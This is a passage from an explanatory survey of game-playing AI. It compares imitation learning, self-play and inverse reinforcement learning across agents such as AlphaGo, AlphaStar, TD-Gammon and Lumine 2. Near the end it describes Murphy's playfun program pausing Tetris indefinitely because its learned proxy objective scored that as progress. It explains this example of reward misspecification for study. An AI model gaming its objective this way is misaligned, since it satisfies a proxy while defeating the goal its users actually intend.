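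The model takes one frame as input and produces the next 16 actions. The team found no benefit from giving it more than one past frame. Magne and colleagues say it reacts quickly but cannot plan far ahead or follow instructions in words. Its training videos lean towards action games played with a controller, so it may do worse in strategy and simulation games. They suggest adding reinforcement learning later to improve its planning and success rates.

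Game-TARS can follow written instructions, and it was tested in less familiar settings. On Minecraft tasks it succeeded about twice as often as the best earlier model. In 3D web games that it hadn't trained on, it did nearly as well as people playing for the first time, and in tests based on shooters it beat general-purpose models from 2025 such as GPT-5. Copying raw keyboard and mouse actions had an advantage only with a lot of data. In smaller Minecraft experiments, it did no better at first than giving the model higher-level commands.

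### Finishing a long game

Most of these tests last a few minutes, which leaves little time for errors to build up. *Lumine* (2025) reports that the first Lumine agent played for much longer, completing 100-minute missions in *Wuthering Waves* and the five-hour first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail* without further training for those games.

Lumine 2 has finished the main stories of two big commercial games, *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) compares the *Cyberpunk 2077* time with an average of about 27.3 hours for human players, though people may stop to look around or read the dialogue. The agent receives five screenshots a second and chooses a keyboard or mouse action after each one, which adds up to about 427,000 actions over 23.7 hours.

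An agent must be able to recover from mistakes to get through so many decisions, and games of this kind make recovery easy. A player who dies restarts from a recent save, and one who takes a wrong turn can still see a marker pointing to the next objective. Most errors therefore set the player back by seconds or minutes, which is the favourable case in the theory of how errors build up.

Lumine 2 started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open Alibaba model already trained on text and images, so it could presumably already read a game's on-screen instructions. This earlier training may help explain why Lumine 2 learned so much from about 75 hours of recordings per game, when VPT's general cloned policy needed over 5,000 hours of one game before it began to make crafting tables. It also means that the results can't all be attributed to copying players.

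Lumine 2 also finished the main story of *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion of *Cyberpunk 2077* that was not in its training data. This tested the agent on new missions more than on a new game, because an expansion keeps the controls and most of the rules of the original. Games such as *Honkai: Star Rail* and *Phantom Blade Zero*, which were also missing from the training data, are a harder test. Zou reports strong performance and hours of progress in these, but not a finished story. Faisal points out that the published results give no success rates for individual games and no count of retries. The completed runs show that the agent can finish those games, but not how often it would.

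Zou writes that controlling the character is no longer the main obstacle. The recurring failures involve memory and in-context learning, which means learning from the current session without changing the network's weights. According to Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026), Lumine 2 can draw on only the last 24 seconds of screenshots and up to 15 of its own earlier pieces of reasoning, which together reach back several minutes. If a player found a locked door in the first hour of a game and the key in the fifth, a person would probably remember the door, but Lumine 2 would have lost it from memory hours earlier. The same limit applies to a rule that a game explains once and the player needs much later.

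### Where the goal comes from

Story games make up for some of this forgetting. They usually list current objectives and mark the next destination on a map, so an agent that can follow the latest objective and survive until the next one may reach the end without planning the whole game. They also usually roll credits when the story is over, which provides a clear test of success even if the agent never received a score in training.

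The shorter tests instead supply a goal through the opening picture. Magne and colleagues chose NitroGen tasks in which that picture makes it clear what to do, and gave every task a definite end. For example, an agent facing a boss in a closed arena can do little except fight. These results are good evidence that copying can produce competent play across many games without a score, as long as something on the screen indicates what to do next.

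Minecraft gives players far fewer hints about what to do. VPT's cloned policy did many of the things people do in the game when left alone for an hour, but Baker and colleagues had no way to ask it for a specific one. When they also trained versions on the videos' captions, written requests had only a weak effect. Later Minecraft models take a goal as input, but someone still has to choose it.

The four agents that killed the Ender Dragon in October 2026 received their goal in words. Faldor and colleagues used general-purpose coding agents, which controlled the game through a library of commands for Minecraft bots instead of a keyboard and mouse. The agents took 14 minutes to get iron tools. VPT, which learned from copying human play and from 22 years of practice, made an iron pickaxe within ten minutes in over 80% of its attempts, but it could not take on a new goal, such as killing the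 dragon, without more training.

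## Does an agent trained only to win outplay one that starts from human games?

An agent in VPT's Minecraft experiment that had no human recordings to learn from earned almost no reward. In backgammon, a network that began with random moves and never copied a human game came close to beating the world's best players. Researchers have trained programs both ways in several games, so the results can be compared, although the paired programs usually differ in other ways too.

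### Two backgammon programs by the same author

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) compares two backgammon programs that Gerald Tesauro built. The first, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games. Its input was the number of checkers at each point on the board, plus features that Tesauro designed by hand to capture expert concepts. It played at a strong intermediate level and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

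The second, TD-Gammon, learned by self-play. Its network estimates the likely outcome of a position. On every turn it scores the position that each legal move would lead to, and the program plays the move with the best score for the side whose turn it is. After each move, training brings the previous estimate closer to the new one. If the network gave White a 60% chance of winning before a move and 70% after it, the 60% was probably too low. The change in the network's weights is

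change = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Yₜ is the estimate at step t, ∇Yₜ is the direction to change the weights to raise that estimate, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier estimates. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

The network's first games were terrible and lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. After a few thousand games, it learned to hit exposed enemy checkers and protect its own. With only the raw board as input, it roughly equalled Neurogammon after 200,000 games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, it became far stronger than Neurogammon. The second comparison is fairer because both programs had the same inputs, and it clearly favours self-play.

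A later version of TD-Gammon lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. TD-Gammon also changed how people play certain opening rolls. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had chosen a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another move, and top players switched to it after it had some success in tournaments. A program that copied expert games from before the switch would have learned to slot.

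Tesauro thought self-play worked so well partly because of the dice. They lead players into a wide variety of positions and help bring every game to an end, even between two random players, so the network always receives a result to learn from. He expected more trouble in games without dice, where two bad players might repeat the same moves forever or settle into a narrow, poor style of play.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

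Go has no dice, and the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board did start from human games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained AlphaGo in three stages:

1. A policy network learned by behaviour cloning from 30 million positions in games on an online Go server. It predicted the human move 57% of the time.
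2. A copy of this network improved through reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It won more than 80% of its games against the original.
3. The improved network played itself, and a separate value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game. An earlier attempt with whole human games had failed because successive positions are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised the results.

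AlphaGo used these networks to guide a search. It simulated thousands of continuations, at each point choosing the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with moves the policy network considers likely and returns to those that lead to well-evaluated positions. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

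The network that copied humans worked better for P than the stronger network from stage 2. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. However, a value network based on the stronger player judged positions better than one based on the network that copied humans. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

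The successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes in the board and returns both a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations. The search produces new move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than p because they take account of what happens next. The program chooses a move using π, plays on to the end, and records the result z as +1 or −1. Training then lowers

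loss = (z − v)² − the sum over all moves a of π(a) × ln p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the prediction of the winner. The second is the cross-entropy loss from behaviour cloning, but with the program's own search in place of the human. AlphaGo Zero is in this sense a copier too, with a teacher that improves whenever the network does.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million self-play games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later chose new ones more often. Human beginners learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training.

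The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In tests on AlphaGo, the two main design changes each added about 600 Elo rating points. A 200-point lead means winning 75% of games.

For a more direct test, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict the moves in human games, and it reached 60.4% accuracy. This network was stronger than the self-taught player at first and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. As in the *Pong* experiment with the printed action number, better prediction of human moves did not mean better play.

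This test compares self-play with copying alone, so it does not show whether starting from human games holds back an agent that goes on to self-play. The closest evidence is a match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which had the same type of network and learning method but started from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. But Master also used hand-made features and an older way of evaluating positions, so the human games may not explain the difference. The match shows that human games were unnecessary in Go, but it is weak evidence that they did lasting harm.

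The same approach soon worked in other board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, starting from random play, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

### Self-play when the opponent's pieces are hidden

In Stratego, unlike in chess and Go, players can't see everything on the board. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. A good player has to bluff and vary their play, because an opponent can exploit predictable play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a self-play agent called DeepNash reached the level of human experts, but the best human players remained stronger.

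*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) closed that gap with Ataraxos, which also starts from scratch. When players hide information, self-play can cycle, with each new strategy beating the last until an old one works again. Ataraxos makes large changes to its policy early in training and smaller ones later, and adjusts a stabilising penalty to match. A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, so the program can search ahead from plausible arrangements.

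Ataraxos, which learned Stratego through self-play, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The games were spread over three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses in an opponent that didn't adapt. Training cost only a few thousand dollars. Self-play was enough to win this match, but Sokota and colleagues had no version trained on human games for comparison, so we don't know how much starting from human games would have helped or hurt.

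Generals.io, an online strategy game, has had agents of both kinds. Two players expand their territory across a grid and try to capture each other's base, but each sees only the squares in and next to their own territory. An agent from 2025 began by copying expert replays, then improved through self-play with extra rewards for progress. It reached the top 25 on the public ranking. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a new agent starting from random play, with a reward based only on winning or losing. It beat the older agent 22–1, and the one loss was due to a connection failure. It also won 189 of 256 games against the player the community regards as the best ever.

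Again, the agents differed in more than their use of human data. The new agent had a different type of network, and its simulator ran about 4,900 times as fast on a graphics processor as the old one did on an ordinary processor. Extra rewards for progress still helped early in training. In a smaller test, agents that received them led those that didn't by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48.

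The new agent also needed help to get started, because two random players on a full-sized map rarely capture anything. Straka and colleagues first placed the bases only 2 to 6 steps apart, where a random player might win by chance, then increased the distance in stages to between 17 and 28 steps.

### Why AlphaStar needed human replays

StarCraft II is a much bigger strategy game of the same general kind. Players gather resources, construct buildings and control hundreds of units in real time, and a game takes thousands of actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained their agent, AlphaStar, by behaviour cloning on 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players, then on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting policy ranked above 84% of human players. After 44 days of reinforcement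 learning, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8%.

AlphaStar's training still used the human data during those 44 days. As with VPT, a penalty discouraged the policy from drifting too far from the one copied from humans. AlphaStar also received extra rewards for following build orders (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) from human games.

Vinyals and colleagues explain why a reward based only on winning and losing wasn't enough to train their agent. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units might eventually do better with aircraft, but its first attempts to build and use them will be clumsy and lose games, so training steers it away from the practice it needs. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to win with aircraft.

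They tested this by removing the human data piece by piece:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the cloned policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for human build orders | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent is rated 418, so the agent without human data was very weak. Surprisingly, reinforcement learning that used the cloned policy only as a starting point added just 84 points to cloning alone. Most of the further gain came from keeping the agent close to human play throughout training.

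These tests used a single map, one pairing of the game's three races, and limited training, so they don't show that self-play could never master StarCraft II from scratch. Straka and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents became superhuman at another complex video game, *Dota 2*, without demonstrations. But the designers of those agents had written detailed rewards for progress during a match, so the agents still depended on human knowledge of the game.

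### Montezuma's Revenge and the first key

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* makes this difficulty easier to see, because it has no opponent and very few rewards. To earn the first points, the character has to climb down a ladder and a rope, go down another ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder to reach a key. If a random player had a 1 in 10 chance at each stage, it would get through all five once in 100,000 attempts. In practice, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

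An agent can learn from demonstrations where the rewards are. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) describes an agent, DQfD, that estimates the return from each action. It first trains on a small set of human recordings, learning to rate the human's action above the others. It then plays for itself and keeps training on a mixture of the recordings and its own games. On the hardest games, it uses the recordings more often as training goes on. It scored 4,739.6 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 3,705.5 for the best earlier method, but did not solve the game.

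Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, got much further with one recording, which they used only to choose where the agent should start, not to give it moves to copy. At first, the agent starts near the end of the recorded game, where it needs only a few correct actions to match the score the human earned from that point on. Once at least 20% of its attempts do so, the starting point moves slightly earlier. This continues until the agent can play from the beginning. For the first key, the agent starts right in front of it and has to make one jump, then starts halfway up the ladder, then before the skull.

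Salimans and Chen explain the gain with a simple game in which the player must choose correctly between two actions N times in a row, and any mistake means starting again. A random player needs around 2ᴺ steps to succeed once, or about a million when N is 20. An agent that learns by working backward from the last step has to discover only one new choice at a time. The total work then grows roughly with N², which is 400 when N is 20.

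Their agent scored 74,500 points, while the human recording scored 71,500. It collected more diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. But when they made the game randomly repeat a quarter of the agent's actions, its average score fell to 10,000. The method also worked much worse on the Atari games *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*, and it needs a simulator that can start from any saved moment.

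Go-Explore later removed the need for a human recording. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019) describes its two phases as exploration and "robustification". In the first phase, the program keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It repeatedly returns to one of them, for example by loading a saved state, and explores at random from there. This lets it continue from the furthest room without repeating the whole dangerous route from the beginning. In the second phase, the best routes it has found replace human demonstrations, and the agent learns from them to play reliably when the game is less predictable.

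### Can a copier beat its teachers?

All the agents that overtook people in these games received a reward at some stage. An agent trained only to copy people would not normally be expected to play better than they do, but chess provides an exception. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, limiting each network's training data to players below a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

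The improvement depends on how the program chooses from the network's probabilities. It can draw a move in proportion to them, as the behaviour cloning programs described earlier do, or it can favour the most likely moves. To control this, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near 0 the program almost always plays the most likely move.

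Suppose that in one position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect copier at τ = 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. This rises to 73% at τ = 0.5 and almost 100% near 0. As in a majority vote, the players' individual mistakes cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a perfect copier at τ = 1 can never beat the best of its teachers, so it needs a lower τ to do so. In real games, most of the gain came from a few positions where a weak player might have made a serious blunder.

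But the vote removes only mistakes that players don't share. If 60% of them fall for the same trap, the copier will fall for it every time. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one in more than random errors. They claim only that the method removes errors, not that it finds ideas beyond human experts.

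A policy trained to copy humans can also play much worse than they do. AlphaStar's cloned policy finished its training on games won by players rated above 6,200, yet its own average rating was about 3,700. Small errors have thousands of chances to build up in a StarCraft II match, far more than in a chess game of perhaps 40 moves a side.

### Is human data a ceiling?

The AlphaGo Zero team argued in 2017 that human data may limit how good a system can become. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) extends the argument beyond games and predicts that new agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) reports Silver and Sutton's view that AI systems will soon have learned most of what human data can teach them in fields such as mathematics and coding.

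The game results mostly support the claim that agents that only copy can't play better than their teachers. The agent in the chess experiment did, but only by a few hundred rating points and only when its teachers were weak.

An agent that starts from human data can surpass it. AlphaGo Master learned from human games and then beat the best professionals 60–0. Salimans and Chen's agent learned from a single recorded human game and outscored it. Removing the human data made AlphaStar far worse, so the data raised the level it could reach with the training available.

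This reply doesn't answer a more limited version of the ceiling argument. A penalty for departing from human play, like AlphaStar's, could also discourage strategies that no human has thought of. Self-play found such strategies in backgammon and Go, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. Starting from human games might therefore help an agent become good but later keep it from becoming better. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master fits this idea, but the two programs differed too much for the match to settle it.

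### Which games suit self-play?

The successful self-play agents all had a way to reach a result they could learn from while they were still bad at the game.

| Game | How a beginner reaches a useful result |
|---|---|
| Backgammon | Dice and forward movement bring every game to an end |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero's games stop after 722 moves at most, and a simple rule scores any final board |
| Generals.io | The bases start close together |
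| *Dota 2* | Designers write rewards for progress |
| StarCraft II | The agent copies human replays |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | The agent starts near a reward in a recording, or explores from saved states |

Learning from reward alone is easier in games with two opposed players. When a game between two copies of the same beginner ends in a win, one copy has done something better than the other, and the opponent improves as the agent does. A beginner playing *Montezuma's Revenge* alone scores 0 again and again, so it has no reward to learn from. An agent playing against an opponent also doesn't need to play as people do, as long as it wins. This changes when it has to cooperate with people, as in the negotiation game Diplomacy.

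Self-play also needs a clear definition of winning, because the agent gets better at whatever it is rewarded for. The rules of Go determine the winner, so each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games had a reliable result without anyone judging it.

Finally, all this practice requires a fast simulator. Ataraxos cost so little partly because its simulator could process millions of moves a second. StarCraft II runs much more slowly, and the AlphaStar team kept 16,000 matches going at once for each of the 12 agents in training. The practice also has to be repeated for each game. Luo and colleagues point out that the success of specialized agents such as AlphaZero and AlphaStar gives little indication of whether a trained policy would work in an unfamiliar game.

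Human games now seem to be a convenience at most when a game has two opposing sides, a definite winner and a fast simulator. They matter more when rewards are rare or practice is limited, because they can save the agent from having to discover long sequences of correct actions by chance.

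## Can a program work out what a player is trying to achieve?

Human recordings made AlphaStar far stronger, but its training also kept it close to human habits. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses recordings to find a reward under which the players' choices make sense. The agent can then look for its own way to earn that reward.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the set of all rewards under which a given policy is the best possible. The main difficulty is that this set is very large.

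### Fitting a reward to recorded play

The set always includes a reward of 0 for every step, whatever the player does, but this reward doesn't explain what the player is trying to achieve. Every way of playing has the same return under it, so every policy is optimal, including the recorded one. Martin points out in a university lecture that any constant reward has this effect. Strictly, a constant other than 0 has it only if all runs are equally long. Otherwise, a positive constant gives the player a reason to prolong the game, and a negative constant gives a reason to cut it short.

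Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter test. Their reward must also predict how often the player takes each course of play, according to the formula

P(course of play) = exp(R) ÷ Z

R is the total reward of that course, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible courses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the earlier formula for human choices, with β set to 1 and whole courses of play as the options. Each extra point of reward makes a course about 2.7 times as likely. A constant reward does badly on this test because it makes all courses equally likely, which predicts aimless play.

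Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Many sets would match the averages in the recordings, such as the average number of coins collected. The formula gives the most even one, so it adds no preference that the recordings don't support.

Ziebart and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are things a program can count, such as coins or steps. Suppose that a player comes to the same fork in ten recordings. One branch leads straight on, and the other is a detour past a coin. The player takes the detour eight times. The program fits the coin's weight as follows:

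1. Start with a weight of 0. Both branches are then equally likely, so the formula predicts 0.5 coins per run on average.
2. Compare this with the recordings, where the average is 0.8. The player collects more coins than predicted, so raise the weight.
3. Calculate the prediction again, and repeat until it matches.

The two match at a weight of about 1.39, which makes the detour exp(1.39) ≈ 4 times as likely as the direct branch. The ten recorded choices are about seven times as probable under this weight as under a weight of 0.

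But other rewards fit the recordings equally well. If the detour takes four extra steps, the recordings determine only the value of the coin minus the penalty for four steps. The coin might be worth 1.39 with no penalty for steps, or 5.39 with a penalty of 1 per step. In a new level where the coin is ten extra steps away, the first reward predicts that the player will still fetch it 80% of the time, and the second predicts about 1%.

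Recordings of the second level would help to decide between these rewards, but more recordings of the first wouldn't. In general, if players follow the exponential formula, recordings from different enough environments determine the reward up to an added constant.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each road by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, and learned from recorded trips how much the drivers disliked each feature. For 53% of unseen trips, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the driver's route by distance. Predicting the fastest route achieved this for 43% of trips. The learned reward therefore captured some of the drivers' preferences beyond saving time. Players learning a game make many more mistakes than experienced taxi drivers, who rarely get lost, so their goals may be harder to infer from their actions.

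### Telling aims from mistakes

If a player leaves a coin behind, they may not want it or they may not have seen it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of watching can tell us which explanation is right without further assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a player as a pair made up of a reward R and a planner p. The reward represents what the player wants. The planner turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the player's skills, habits and blind spots. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, so further recordings would add nothing.

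Consider a chess player who tries to win but sometimes loses a queen by accident. At least five pairs fit this player's moves exactly:

| Reward | Planner | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Winning is good | Skilled but makes mistakes | The player wants to win |
| Winning is bad | The same planner, but it treats good as bad | The player wants to lose and is terrible at it |
| Everything is worth 0 | Makes the observed moves whatever the reward | The player wants nothing |
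| Each observed move earns 1 | Takes the highest immediate reward | The player wants to make exactly these moves |
| Each observed move earns −1 | Takes the lowest immediate reward | The player wants to avoid exactly these moves |

The pairs predict the same moves, so they differ only when someone uses the inferred reward to build a better player. An agent trained on the first reward would try to win, and one trained on the second would try to lose.

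Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough, so an agent can't find a policy that is safe under every reward that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the agent's loss as regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return it gets. Whatever policy the agent follows, its regret under at least one of these rewards is at least half of the largest regret possible.

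Preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, does not rule out the last three pairs in the table, even though they are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of these three pairs. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying its planner to its reward produces the policy. The three absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest.

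Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is probably much more complex, because it has to specify which parts of the player's behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In a shopping experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of human aims would have to treat this effect as a mistake, measure it for each kind of product, and do the same for many other biases.

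One objection to the conjecture is that a complex pair could still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour. A player's moves are complex, and if they really result from an aim and an imperfect way of pursuing it, the shortest program that produces them might have those same two parts. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the correct one, because they would have to produce the policy first. Similarly, in physics, a "law" that merely lists every event in history would fit all the evidence, but few scientists conclude that simplicity doesn't help them find the real laws.

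This objection weakens the case for the three absurd pairs, but it doesn't rule out the explanation that the player wants to lose. That pair only adds two minus signs to the correct one. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, and the minus signs take five bits, the reversed aim still has about a 3% chance of being right. That is a high risk for an agent that will pursue the aim with superhuman skill. It is also unclear whether people's brains contain anything like a separate reward and planner. If they don't, the shortest program that reproduces a player's moves might contain neither.

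Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the program needs some normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. People make them all the time, which is how they can agree that a chess player who loses a queen has blundered. In chess, assuming that players want to win is enough to exclude the last four pairs.

Most inference methods assume that people choose the best action with some random noise. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), this assumption is wrong in most situations. It works well for random slips, which average out, but it makes repeated mistakes look like preferences. If a beginner falls for the same trap in nine games out of ten, an exponential model of the noise implies that falling for it is worth 2.2 points more than avoiding it.

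### Murphy's rising numbers

Tom Murphy assumed, much more crudely, that some number in the game's memory goes up when the player is winning. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes two programs for games on the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. Murphy published the paper on April Fools' Day with a note that the work was real.

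The console has 2,048 bytes of main memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. A game usually keeps each important fact in a fixed place, so one byte might hold the number of lives and another the current level. Murphy's programs read this memory and ignore the picture and sound. They run the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console exactly. Repeating the same button presses produces the same game.

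The first program, learnfun, takes a recording of the buttons a person pressed. For *Super Mario Bros.*, Murphy recorded about 4,000 frames, or just over a minute of play. The program replays the recording and looks for bytes in the game's memory that tend to rise.

A single byte is often misleading. When Mario finishes a level, for example, his position on the screen drops back to a low number. The program therefore compares lists of bytes the way a dictionary orders words, by the first place where they differ. If the list is (world, level, position), going from (1, 1, 200) to (1, 2, 10) counts as progress because the world is the same and the level has risen. The fall in position doesn't matter. Going from (1, 4, 200) to (2, 1, 10) also counts, because the world has risen.

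Nobody tells the program which bytes hold the world or the level. It builds each list as follows:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Find all the bytes that rise at least once, and never fall, between successive frames in which the bytes already on the list stay the same.
3. Pick one of them at random and add it to the end of the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no suitable bytes remain.

Players sometimes step back to get around an obstacle, so checking every frame would disqualify Mario's position. The program therefore also builds lists from short sections of the recording and from samples such as every hundredth frame. It weights each list based on how far the list rises between the start and end of the whole recording, and gives lists that fall overall a weight of 0. An early bug gave lists credit just for starting high. Murphy noticed it while writing the paper, and fixing it greatly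 improved the play.

The second program, playfun, searches for button presses that make the lists rise. It draws on short sequences from the human recording, each ten frames or a sixth of a second long, because players hold buttons down and rarely use most of the possible combinations. It keeps 40 possible futures, which are longer sequences lasting up to 13 seconds. At each step it does the following:

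1. Take about 40 candidates for the next ten frames, most of them from the beginnings of the futures.
2. Try each candidate in the emulator, followed by each of the 40 futures, and return to the saved starting point every time.
3. Choose the candidate with the best total from the futures in which the weighted lists rise.
4. Discard the worst futures, and replace them with new random ones or altered copies of the best.

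This comes to about 1,600 simulated continuations for every sixth of a second of play. Computing 16 seconds of play took about an hour on a powerful desktop computer.

Murphy adjusted the settings for *Super Mario Bros.* and then used them unchanged on six other games. Mario finished the first level every time, and the corrected version also finished the second in each of about three attempts. The game suits the method because Mario moves mostly to the right, and his position, level and score all rise as he does. The search also found a bug in the game that lets a falling Mario "stomp" on an enemy above him. In the third level, Mario jumped into a pit that was easy to avoid. Murphy thinks this happened because the lists did not include lives, so dying only set Mario back a short distance, while the other futures were making little progress.

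In *Pac-Man*, the rising score guided the search well while there were dots nearby. Eventually none of the 40 futures the search considered reached another dot, so the score no longer guided it, and Pac-Man ran into the ghosts with 13 dots left.

The program did better at *Bubble Bobble* than Murphy expected for a game in which the player jumps around a single screen with no obvious direction to follow. It got further than the human recording. When the character was on its last life and surrounded by monsters, the program paused the game for about 1,000 frames, then resumed and killed three of them in quick succession. It could pause because the recorded sequences included the Start button, which Murphy had pressed to begin the game. Some numbers, such as the position in the music, probably kept rising during the pause, so waiting looked like slight progress. Meanwhile, the program kept replacing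 its futures until it happened to find a good one.

The lists cannot represent the goal of *The Karate Kid*, because a player wins a fight by reducing the opponent's health and learnfun looks only for numbers that rise. The character often punched when nobody was near and used up his strongest kicks early. He still got further than the recording, reaching the final round of the tournament, so even a search with the wrong target can win easy fights. Murphy suggests letting the program track falling numbers too, but warns that it might then find an explanation for almost any short recording.

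In *Color a Dinosaur*, the player colours in parts of a picture, with no score and no way to win or lose. The program coloured two dinosaurs in a way that looked random, and Murphy could find no objective for a person to discover either. The method depends on numbers that rise as play improves, but in this game no result is better than another.

In *Tetris*, the program played worse than random. The game gives a few points for every piece that lands, so the program treated dropping pieces quickly as progress, even when they fitted badly. Completing a line takes several well-placed pieces, and the program looked at most 13 seconds ahead, which was probably too short to show the benefit. It never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and never resumed.

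The same mechanism produced the pauses in *Bubble Bobble* and *Tetris*. In *Bubble Bobble*, new random button presses could still lead to an escape. In *Tetris*, the pile had reached the top, and the game ended in every future the program tried after resuming. Staying paused scored at least as well, so the program never resumed. It had no separate aim of avoiding defeat. It had learned which numbers rose while a person was playing, but not what the person was trying to achieve.

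These results also depended heavily on the emulator, which let the program try 1,600 continuations and then go back to the present. A person can't do that, and it made up for the program's very rough idea of what the player wanted.

### Using a classifier as the reward

Murphy's method won't work if the agent has only the picture on the screen, because a screen contains thousands of pixels and none of them simply rises when the player is winning. Adversarial imitation gets a reward from pictures by training two networks against each other. One is the agent's policy. The other is a classifier, which estimates the probability D that a piece of play came from the human recordings rather than from the agent. Training repeats three steps:

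1. The agent plays, and the program stores the situations it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. The classifier trains on a mixture of this play and the human recordings, learning to tell them apart.
3. The agent trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for play that the classifier considers human.

A common reward is

r = −ln(1 − D)

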